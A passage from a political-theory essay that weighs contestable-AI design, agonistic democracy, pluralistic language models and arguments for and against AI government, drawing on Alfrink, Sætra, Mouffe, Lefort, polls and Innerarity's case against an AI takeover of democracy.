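Designers of contestable AI try to give people comparable powers over automated decisions. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines such systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life, from the first plans onwards. It reviews research published between 2016 and 2021 and groups that research's recommendations into five system features and six practices for developers.

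Before a system makes decisions, its developers estimate whom it might harm and decide who may contest what and who must respond. They also let the people affected argue about how to turn their lives into data, which Alfrink and colleagues call an agonistic approach to machine learning. A welfare office, for instance, might record a missed appointment as a refusal to cooperate, while claimants might say it usually means a child was sick. Some participants could be selected as jurors are, and others elected. The argument has to continue as the system changes, because a single consultation can easily become what critics call "participation theater".

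While the system is deciding, officials can override it or add facts it lacks. An outside body can also run a second system on the same cases and send any case where the results differ to a person.

After a decision, the people affected should get an explanation of how the system reached it and a justification for it. They can then ask for review by somebody who has the authority to change the outcome and more information than the machine supplied. If they win, they should get a new decision, a reversal or compensation. Alfrink and colleagues add that groups should be able to appeal together, and that publishing appeals would help people find others in the same position. Australia's Robodebt claimants had to rely on volunteers to help them find one another.

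Two of the recommendations need more caution. The first is that the system should learn from appeals. This is sensible for plain errors, but people with time and education appeal more often, so the system might become gentler with wealthy districts without anybody having decided that it should. The second is that nobody should fully automate replies to a challenge. Following the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, Alfrink and colleagues argue that computation can show how a decision came about but not why it is justified. This reason is weak now that language models write plausible justifications. A better one is that whoever replies must be able to concede the point and then change something.

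### Camera cars in a European city

Dutch cities such as Amsterdam and Rotterdam use "scan cars" that photograph number plates to find parking offences. *Reclaiming the human dimension in automated urban enforcement services*, a chapter based on design workshops about these cars, argues that such automation makes enforcement more efficient but sidelines context and citizens' voices. For example, a photograph may not show that a driver has stopped to help her father into his wheelchair.

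Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, made a video of an imaginary camera car that motorists and residents could contest. They showed it to 17 civil servants who work with AI in a large northwestern European city and interviewed them about what would stand in the way. The interviews identified three difficulties: ensuring that the citizens who take part represent the rest, fitting any new channel for disputes into the city's existing democratic practices, and building the city's capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. The study shows which obstacles officials expect, but it can't show whether contestation works, since the car existed only on video and no motorists took part.

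A motorist who objects to the camera car might have any of three complaints. She may contest the decision, because she was helping her father. She may contest the rule, because it gives everybody too little time to stop. Or she may contest the purpose, because she doesn't want camera cars patrolling the streets at all. An official can settle the first complaint without addressing the other two.

A system's purpose can also change after it is in use. *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* (Alfrink, 2023) describes how police in Rotterdam used scan cars during the pandemic to check whether people were keeping their distance. A reprimand followed in December 2022, after the distancing rules had ended. An appeal against a parking fine would not have raised this use of the cars.

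### Information that people can use

To contest a rule or a purpose, people need to know about more than their own case. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue that developers mostly publish technical accounts of how a model works, which residents can't understand or act on. They call transparency meaningful when an organization can produce the information, when it relates to people's own experience, and when it gives them a way to change something.

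The same document can pass this test for one group and fail it for another. A freedom-of-information request does little for most individuals, who find both the procedure and the reply hard to understand, but it can be a strong tool for a committed citizens' group. Murray-Rust and colleagues also describe Turkopticon, a website built for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon gave these workers no way to share information about their employers. Turkopticon let them rate employers, which helped them avoid bad ones and press together for better work.

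Murray-Rust and colleagues write that Mouffe's agonistic pluralism is the political ideal behind contestable AI. Their guiding image is an "Agonistic Arena", which Alfrink and others evaluated as a metaphor for public AI in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*. In the arena, people treat conflict as productive, watch the system continuously and keep its arrangements reversible. Murray-Rust and colleagues contrast this with participatory design, which tends to aim at agreement and can co-opt participants.

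Mouffe would probably welcome the reversibility but find the scope for conflict too narrow. People can dispute how a public body uses a system, but that body usually remains in charge whoever wins, whereas the adversaries in her theory want to replace one another in power. Murray-Rust and colleagues come closer to her view when they say that people should be able to act on how a city commissions and deploys AI, because the city chooses a supplier and a task before any decision is made about a resident.

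### News recommenders

News websites and social media platforms use recommender systems to pick a few of thousands of articles for each reader. Researchers who want these systems to serve democracy usually call for a diverse selection, and measure diversity by topic or viewpoint. Marijn Sax, in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022), observes that most of these measures are based on a liberal or deliberative theory of democracy, in which news should inform citizens so that they can reason together. A recommender built on such a theory might give a reader balanced reports on vaccination and leave out an angry column by a nurse.

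An agonistic measure would make room for the column. Other researchers have proposed one measure of how often people from marginalized groups appear and another of how strongly an article provokes its readers. Sax likes both but warns against maximizing provocation, since too much could teach readers to see their opponents as enemies. He suggests a future system might estimate how much provocation each reader can take before that happens, though he concedes that no current method could do this reliably.

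The suggestion fits poorly with the rest of his argument. To learn when a reader starts to hate people, a company would need intimate data about her, and Sax warns that the search for better diversity measures gives companies a reason to collect more data and so gain more power over readers. He is more persuasive on who controls the recommender. Editors, engineers and business managers within one news organization may want different things from it, and outsiders can rarely tell whose aims prevailed. Readers also stop noticing a recommender as they get used to it, which makes them less likely to question it.

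For Sax, a varied mix of articles is only a partial answer, because readers also need to know who chose the measure of variety and where to object. Newspapers have always had an editorial line, but their readers could see it, write to a named editor or buy another paper. Someone who receives a mixed selection from a platform may never learn that the platform has an editorial line.

### Many answers from one model

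Developers of language models face a similar choice. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to preserve the disagreement that a single averaged reward can hide. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims for it. Overton pluralism offers a range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism lets users or institutions choose the values, and distributional pluralism reflects the distribution of views in a population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) also discusses these aims, which Vishwarupe and colleagues consider incomplete. Sorensen's categories were not designed to assess whether any of these aims keeps conflict open, so the test that follows is an inference from Mouffe.

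Suppose people in North and South ask a chatbot whether the country should adopt policy A, which favours growth, or policy B, which favours equality. An Overton model sets out the case for each, so a reader in North may meet South's argument for the first time, which is useful. But Ratto and colleagues ask what counts as reasonable, and for whom. The range of reasonable answers resembles the meta-consensus of Dryzek and Niemeyer, except that a company sets it rather than the parties to the dispute. Mouffe's objection to Rawls's "reasonable" doctrines applies here too, because people whose views fall outside the range have nobody to argue with. The model shows the conflict among views within the range but closes off conflict over which views belong in it.

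A steerable model can do more. South's party could direct it to put equality first, draft a programme and find the weak points in North's programme. The party could then take the result into an election, so the model would contribute to a political contest that takes place elsewhere. When people use the same model alone at home, it may only tell each of them what she already thinks. The developer also decides how users may steer the model, which could leave a movement with unwelcome aims less well equipped than its rivals.

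Ratto and colleagues draw on Habermas and want steering to work more like deliberation. Several AI agents would take different roles, such as clinician, administrator and patient advocate, and criticize one another's claims until a vote, an arbitrator or a human ended the exchange. Users could read the record to see where to object. However, the agents would have nothing at stake, and reading their argument would not give a patient an ally.

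A distributional model in a country where 70 per cent favour A would recommend A about 70 times in 100. The minority view would appear in the other answers, but anyone who asked only once would see a single recommendation. The model could also become outdated. If South's campaigners won over 25 people in every 100, support for B would rise to 55 per cent, but the model would still recommend A 70 times in 100 until somebody updated it. The developer must also choose which population to represent, and if the survey left out migrant workers, the answers would not reflect their views. Ratto and colleagues recognize that such choices are matters of policy. They propose weighting positions by expertise and fairness as well as by numbers, and showing users which groups and sources lie behind an answer. They leave testing for later work, and the weights would need as much justification as the weight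 on growth.

### Decisions, rules and purposes

The table compares how far these designs would let a person contest a decision, the rule behind it and the system's purpose. It includes a working prototype by Alfrink, a charging station for electric cars. According to TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation*, the station shows users a record of its charging speeds and lets them complain about unfair treatment.

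| Design | The decision | The rule | The purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging station | Users file complaints | Only if the operator acts on the complaints | Out of reach |
| Contestable AI framework | People appeal to somebody who can reverse it | Groups appeal together, and some help shape the model | People can object at the planning stage, but the operator decides |
| Meaningful transparency | People learn enough to object | People can compare cases and spot a pattern | People see how a city commissions a system, but need other means to stop it |
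| Agonistic news recommender | Readers see a wider range of articles | Readers would need to know who chose the measure | Sax raises the question without proposing a procedure |
| Pluralistic language model | Users read or request a different answer | The developer sets the range, the permitted directions or the population | Out of reach |

Existing designs are best at letting people contest decisions, because a decision affects a particular person and a wrong one can be corrected easily. They let people contest rules when those people can pool their cases. They barely let people contest purposes, partly because the chance comes too late. By the time anyone receives a fine, the city has bought the cars, signed a contract and reassigned the wardens who used to walk the streets.

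People may not need a mechanism inside the system to contest its purpose, however. One of the propositions that accompany Alfrink's doctoral thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, is that people govern AI most responsibly "through democracy itself". The civil servants' wish to connect disputes with existing democratic practices is consistent with this view. Residents who oppose camera cars can campaign for a council that will scrap them, which moves the conflict over purpose into an election, where Mouffe would expect to find it.

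An optimizing AI government would remove that way out, because it would do the council's job. A resident of South who thought the country should stop pursuing growth altogether could appeal a hospital closure, and perhaps join a case against the weight the system gave to growth. But she would have nowhere to propose a different objective unless the designers had kept an elected body outside the system with the power to set one. Porto Alegre's experience suggests that such a body would also need to be protected by a law that neither the system nor its operators could change.

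## Objections to using these theories against AI government

A defender of AI government could accept an elected body that sets the objective and still want machines to decide everything else. Sætra (2020) argues for nearly this in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He does not discuss Schmitt, Lefort, Mouffe or Rancière, but he is a good opponent for them because he does not assume that democracy is good.

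### Sætra's defence

The argument has three premises.

1. People should judge policies by the fundamental moral values of their society, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
2. A society should carry out the policies that come out best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas, including complex economic ones.

Sætra concludes that AI should have the power to make policy. He calls his defence shallow because it leaves aside bias, privacy and freedom, and he grants the third premise only for the sake of argument. To isolate the political questions, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints from people and returns policies. In tests, it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it does so. He then considers five objections to using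 it.

| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need to take part in politics to be satisfied | Few take part now, and some philosophers value other ways of life more |
| People will not accept a government in which they have no part | They could still debate values, and all would be equally excluded from making policy |
| Machines should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | By that rule, drivers would have to give up brake assist |
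| Nobody can follow an AI's reasoning | Politicians can't follow their economists' reasoning either, and can judge both by results |
| Nobody is responsible when a computer decides | A supervising council or the AI's makers can answer for it |

The comparison with brake assist is weak, because a driver who brakes already wants to stop, whereas a system that sets hospital budgets has to choose between things that different people want. Sætra's argument is stronger when he requires that people keep control of society's goals, supervise the system and be able to manage without it. He thinks that no group would have a reason to object to the system's rule if it were not a human creation, but real systems have makers, who often seek profit.

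An agonist might answer that conflict over ends is essential to democracy, so a government that hands policy to a machine is undemocratic. That would show that AI rule is wrong only if undemocratic government is worse, which Sætra does not assume. He takes an "agnostic stance" on the value of democracy because anyone who starts by assuming its value must count every challenge to it as bad. If an AI government produced better schools and fewer deaths, he could say that these outcomes matter more than whether the government counts as democratic.

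Sætra has the better argument there. The agonists have a stronger case against his first premise, that politicians can find a society's values and hand them to a machine. The people of North and South weigh outcomes differently, so appealing to "better outcomes" cannot settle whether policy A is better than policy B. Testing the system would not help, because the tests would show only that it is good at reaching the goals people gave it.

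The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a standard that does not depend on a definition of democracy. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he holds that people can properly govern through algorithms if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. Good outcomes bear mainly on the first condition. Lefort and Mouffe focus mostly on the other two, so their arguments can count against AI rule even when it produces the promised results.

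Sætra has since become more cautious. In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that government always mixes technocracy and democracy, but people should be wary of "trying to go all out". According to the University of Oslo's summary of one of his talks, those who value democracy may need new and stronger defences of it.

### Courts and central banks

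A second objection is that the critics' argument also applies to institutions that most democrats want to keep. The critics say that a government does wrong when it removes a question of ends from dispute. Constitutional courts, central banks and civil services do this all the time, so it can't be what is wrong with AI government. Sætra similarly argues that anyone who condemns an AI technocracy must also condemn many current practices.

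The critics can reply by asking who can reopen the question. The British Treasury sets the Bank of England's inflation target and must restate it at least once a year, and Parliament could end the Bank's independence with an ordinary law. The European Central Bank defines price stability for itself, and changing its mandate would require a treaty ratified by every member state. A critic can accept the first arrangement and object to the second without wanting the public to set interest rates directly.

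After this reply, the critics can no longer object to a body merely because it depoliticizes a question. They have to show that voters could not take the question back. Voters could take it back from an AI that set interest rates under the Bank of England's rules. The objection therefore defeats a general suspicion of expert bodies, but it does not justify an AI system that chooses policy for a whole country.

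A government could still reach such a system in small steps. Suppose a parliament gives twenty AI systems one narrow, revocable mandate each. No single mandate would be worse than a central bank's, but together they might cover most of what the state does. A parliament that revoked one would find that the other nineteen systems' plans depended on it. Sætra calls this gradual spread "AI creep" and warns that it could produce a technocracy that nobody designed or voted for.

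### Tasks with agreed ends

Much of what governments do, such as supplying clean water and paying pensions on time, provokes little argument about ends. If the critique concerns only conflict over ends, it gives no reason to keep AI out of this work, which takes up most officials' time.

It can be hard to tell when ends are agreed, though. Sætra suggests that AI could run traffic lights to speed up traffic and reduce casualties, but somebody has to weigh even these seemingly uncontroversial aims against each other. Suppose keeping a crossing green for pedestrians ten seconds longer would let 40 frail people a day cross without fear but delay 6,000 drivers by ten seconds each, or 60,000 seconds in all. An AI that minimized delay would refuse the extra time unless its designers valued each of those 40 crossings at 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, of drivers' time. Residents would disagree sharply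 about whether that value was fair.

The objection still holds for most traffic lights, and a council meeting could deal with the crossing. The critics can fairly ask only that someone other than the operator decide whether the ends are agreed. Sætra describes a promising way to do this in WeBuildAI, a project whose participants helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. The participants had to balance efficiency against equity, even though they presumably all wanted to feed people.

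### The costs of conflict

People who have lived through conflict may value it less than agonists do. Conflict can kill people and delay decisions that everyone needs, and it favours groups large enough to win. If an AI government spared people these harms, they might reasonably accept losing the chance to contest society's ends.

Northern Ireland offers evidence for both sides of this debate. About 3,500 people died there between the late 1960s and 1998 in a conflict over whether the region should belong to the United Kingdom or a united Ireland. The 1998 peace agreement left that question open, but it gave both communities a share in government and let each keep campaigning for its aim, much as Mouffe would recommend, and most of the killing stopped. Critics of conflict often compare AI rule with civil war, but most countries would be comparing it with elections, which already contain conflict.

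The harm done by delay is a harder objection to answer. From January 2017 to January 2020 Northern Ireland's parties could not form a government, and civil servants ran the departments without ministers. One senior official approved a waste incinerator costing about £240 million, and in 2018 a court ruled that he had no power to do so. An agonist has no good objection to an AI caretaker that kept hospitals funded during such a deadlock, under a mandate that ended when ministers returned. But a party that liked the caretaker's decisions would be in no hurry to end the deadlock.

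The objection is partly right about neglected minorities. Parties competing for votes have little reason to court 1 per cent of the population, and a majority can vote against a small group, as Colorado's did in 1992. An AI that gave extra weight to the worst off could serve a small group better than an election does. But somebody would have to choose that weight and keep it in place, and the majority could press for its removal. Courts struck down the Colorado measure only because its opponents could rely on a constitutional right. Small groups need such rights under either system, and would find those rights harder to defend without an opposition.

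### Would people accept an AI in place of politicians?

Some people say they would give AI a role in government. In a poll by Spain's IE University, a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions (Bischof, 2019). IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) put support for a different proposal at half. In the United States, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports a poll of likely voters under 40 sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The Collective Intelligence Project regularly surveys people around the world about AI.

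| Poll | Who answered | Proposal or claim | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bischof, on IE University's poll of January 2019 | 2,500 adults in western Europe | AI makes policy decisions instead of politicians | 25% |
| IE University, January 2021 | 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the US | Cut the number of members of parliament and give their seats to an algorithm | 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans, 75% of Chinese |
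| Rasmussen Reports, 31 October to 2 November 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | Advanced AI controls most public policy decisions | 41%, with 49% against |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | 1,103 people in 69 countries | AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives | 36.6% |

The wording affected these answers. IE University asked in 2021 about an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". People in North and South could both favour an AI that maximized their own interests, but no single AI could maximize both sets of interests. The published results show no "don't know" option. IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, overstated the proposal in the question, which was to give an algorithm only some of the seats. Support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31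 per cent in Britain. Much of the rise from 25 to 51 per cent in two years probably came from the change of question.

People seem much more willing to accept AI as an adviser than as a ruler. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 per cent of 1,052 people surveyed in the Collective Intelligence Project's fourth round trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. But only 3.7 per cent were willing to let AI make the actual choice, according to CleanTechnica's account of the project's findings, *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar distinction among Americans, 34 per cent of whom would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call.

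In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), only 3 per cent of Americans said they would rely solely on an AI that had proved more accurate than people at reading medical scans, while 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human. Patients and doctors agree on the end in this case, so the result counts against the view that people care only about outcomes. But respondents may also have doubted that the AI would be as accurate in their own case.

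Together, the polls weaken the claim that citizens would never regard an AI government as legitimate. They also show that a politician could plausibly win votes by proposing one. NBC Washington reports that Oscar Jonsson, a researcher on the 2021 survey, linked its result to a long decline in belief in democracy. Some of the support may therefore be a protest against politicians.

But even a large majority for AI rule would not show that people agreed on its ends, or that they would still want it in ten years. In December 1851, three years after France gave all men the vote, about 92 per cent of voters approved Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte's coup. Bonaparte had arrested leading opponents, and the vote gave him authority to write a constitution that left little room for opposition. Even a free vote could not have included people who came of age later. Consent to a government counts for more when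 people can withdraw it, and a single vote for an AI ruler would not show that they could.

### Is an AI takeover of democracy impossible?

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take‑over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) argues that a machine could never take over politics by knowing better than people. He grants that people might hand politics to an AI anyway, but thinks they would get worse decisions.

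Innerarity first argues that algorithms need clear categories and problems that somebody has already defined, but political problems are ambiguous, and people often dispute what the problem is. Machines also face the "frame problem", the difficulty of telling which facts matter in a situation that nobody foresaw. He thinks better technology will not help, because the limit applies to algorithms "whatever [their] evolutionary state".

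Innerarity's argument does not hold for the systems of 2026. He describes AI as a set of "if… then" rules with answers of 0 or 1. That fits Robodebt, but language models learn from examples, interpret vague requests in context and can suggest that a question is the wrong one to ask. The use of binary code proves little, since a computer can store a poem as zeros and ones without making it any less ambiguous. Innerarity also says that a child can recognize a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. A user can now show a model one photograph of an unfamiliar object and ask it to find the object in others. The model can do this only because its developers trained it on vast numbers of images, but that would not matter to a government using it. Models still misjudge what is relevant, sometimes badly, so Innerarity could argue that they are unreliable. But this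 would not show that every future system will be.

Innerarity's second argument does not depend on how capable AI is. He says politics begins when people have consulted every expert and gathered all the evidence and still don't know what to do. North and South could have perfect forecasts for policies A and B and still have to choose. But in that case neither the voters nor the machine knows better, so the voters must have the last word because they have the right to decide. Innerarity does say that democracy owes its ultimate legitimacy to popular authorization. His case is therefore close to Lefort's, and it relies less on limits to what machines can know than his title suggests.

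### Who answers for an algorithmic ruler?

The philosopher John Danaher has argued that rule by algorithms, or "algocracy", is illegitimate because people cannot see how the algorithms decide. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that secrecy does not make rule illegitimate by itself, but does when it leads rulers to violate their obligations to the public and the public's rights. A minister who refuses a permit without explanation, for instance, violates a duty to the applicant. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so standards made for human rulers apply less strongly to them, and critics need new grounds for calling them illegitimate.

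This is a good answer to Danaher, but it leaves out the people who put the algorithm in power. In the Robodebt case the court declared the government's demand invalid, and nobody thought the software's lack of duties was a defence. The argument also does little to weaken the agonists' case. Lefort's objection to a permanent ruler would apply even to an AI whose code was entirely public, so his work could provide one of the new grounds the article asks for.

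Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, also hold that when an AI coerces somebody, the coercion comes mainly from whoever set its rules. They ask whether the people affected by an AI or experts in ethics should decide what it may do. People disagree about right and wrong, so experts can't prove their answer correct, and a democratic procedure might supply the missing justification. They set out four claims that anyone who favors the democratic procedure would have to defend.

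1. An AI's rules can really coerce the people who use it.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion in some other way.

An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces people only if they cannot easily use another assistant or go to the butcher. So experts could set the rules for consumer AI products as long as people had several differently aligned AIs to choose from.

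Steingrüber and Baum do not discuss AI government, but their analysis suggests that the democratic case is much stronger there. A citizen cannot switch to a rival tax system, so the first claim is easy to defend, and competition cannot protect her. Experts would have to rely on the paper's other suggestion, a rule for choosing when unsure which moral view is right. The rule weights each view by how likely it is to be correct and picks the option with the highest weighted average score.

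Under this rule, experts who thought North's and South's views equally likely to be right would choose policy B, as if they had averaged the two regions. They would choose policy A only if they were more than about 64 per cent confident in North's view. The rule turns a dispute between citizens into experts' uncertainty about which view is right, and citizens could change the result only by changing the experts' confidence.

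Democratic decisions also face objections, because any vote needs rules about who takes part and how votes are counted, and people can reasonably reject those rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, which resembles Mouffe's point that no procedure is neutral. They also argue that principles everybody accepts may be too thin to govern an AI, so designers would have to add content, which would reintroduce coercion.

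Another democratic argument relies on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time and judges independently, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 84 per cent of the time, and one among 1,001 almost always. But the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which people doubt when they disagree about ends. It could also be applied to experts voting among themselves. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that expert judgment and public participation may each be insufficient alone, and favour combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

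### An AI referee, or several AI advocates

An AI could also enforce the rules of political contest and leave the contest itself to people. If agonists object to AI because it decides ends, they should not object to an AI that only runs elections fairly.

Some of the rules affect the outcome more than they seem to. Suppose 30 of 50 voters support one party and 20 support another, and a referee divides them into five districts of ten. The larger party can win all five seats or only two, depending on where the referee draws the lines. Districts are equal in size in both cases, so somebody must also tell the referee whether to aim for proportional seats, close races or compact districts. Deciding which parties may stand is even harder, because Mouffe's theory provides no neutral way to do it.

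An AI referee also needs the losers' trust. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 American adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and found that 32 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. AI refereeing works best for narrow jobs, such as checking campaign accounts, where rival parties can run the same check with their own systems and a court can overrule the result. Agonists have little reason to oppose its use in such cases.

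Several AIs could instead argue for rival parties while people judged between them. This proposal withstands the agonists' criticism better than any other in this section, because the parties still compete for power and voters can still remove the winner. It could also help a small party that can't afford economists. The most likely problem is one Downs described, that people with the means to supply information gain influence beyond their own votes. A rich party might buy a far more capable advocate, and the state could respond by giving every party the same access to AI.

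### If voters set the ends and machines choose the means

Under Sætra's division of labour, voters would keep control of the goals, which answers many of the usual complaints about AI rule. Each of the four theorists could still object to it, though these objections are inferences from their work.

Schmitt could ask who decides whether something is an end or a means. Raising the retirement age may look like a means of balancing the pension fund, but for a bricklayer with a bad back it determines how he will spend his sixties. In a 1934 preface to *Political Theology*, Schmitt wrote that a decision about whether something is unpolitical is always a political decision. Whoever draws the line between ends and means would therefore have more power than the voters who choose the ends or the machine that chooses the means. Sætra could let an elected council make the final decision about where the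 line falls, which would meet the objection if the council had time to look at what the machine was doing.

Lefort would probably object least, because parties would still compete to set the objective. But he would worry about Sætra's idea that politics should find a society's fundamental values. A body that announced what the whole society valued would be claiming to know its ultimate goals, as totalitarian parties did, and anyone who disagreed would appear to oppose the nation. The proposal would be safer if everyone described the objective as the programme of the side that won the last election.

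Mouffe could deny that people settle their ends before they fight over the means. For many socialists, public ownership of the railways is part of what equality requires. A machine that treated ownership as a means would choose private operators if they were cheaper, and the socialists would lose without a vote on the question. People also form political loyalties around causes like this one, and few would campaign passionately for a higher weight on equality. A defender of AI government could let parties put disputed means on the ballot as well, but each addition would leave the machine with less to decide.

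Rancière could object that Sætra's proposal assigns wishes to the people and intelligence to the machine. Jeanne Deroin's federation of workers' associations was a plan for organizing work and credit, so it concerned means as much as ends. Under Sætra's scheme, a seamstress could vote for prosperity but would have no recognized way to say how workshops should be run. The scheme could give her one by letting any group submit a policy, publishing the machine's forecast of its effects, and letting voters choose it over the machine's policy, even though they would sometimes choose the worse one.
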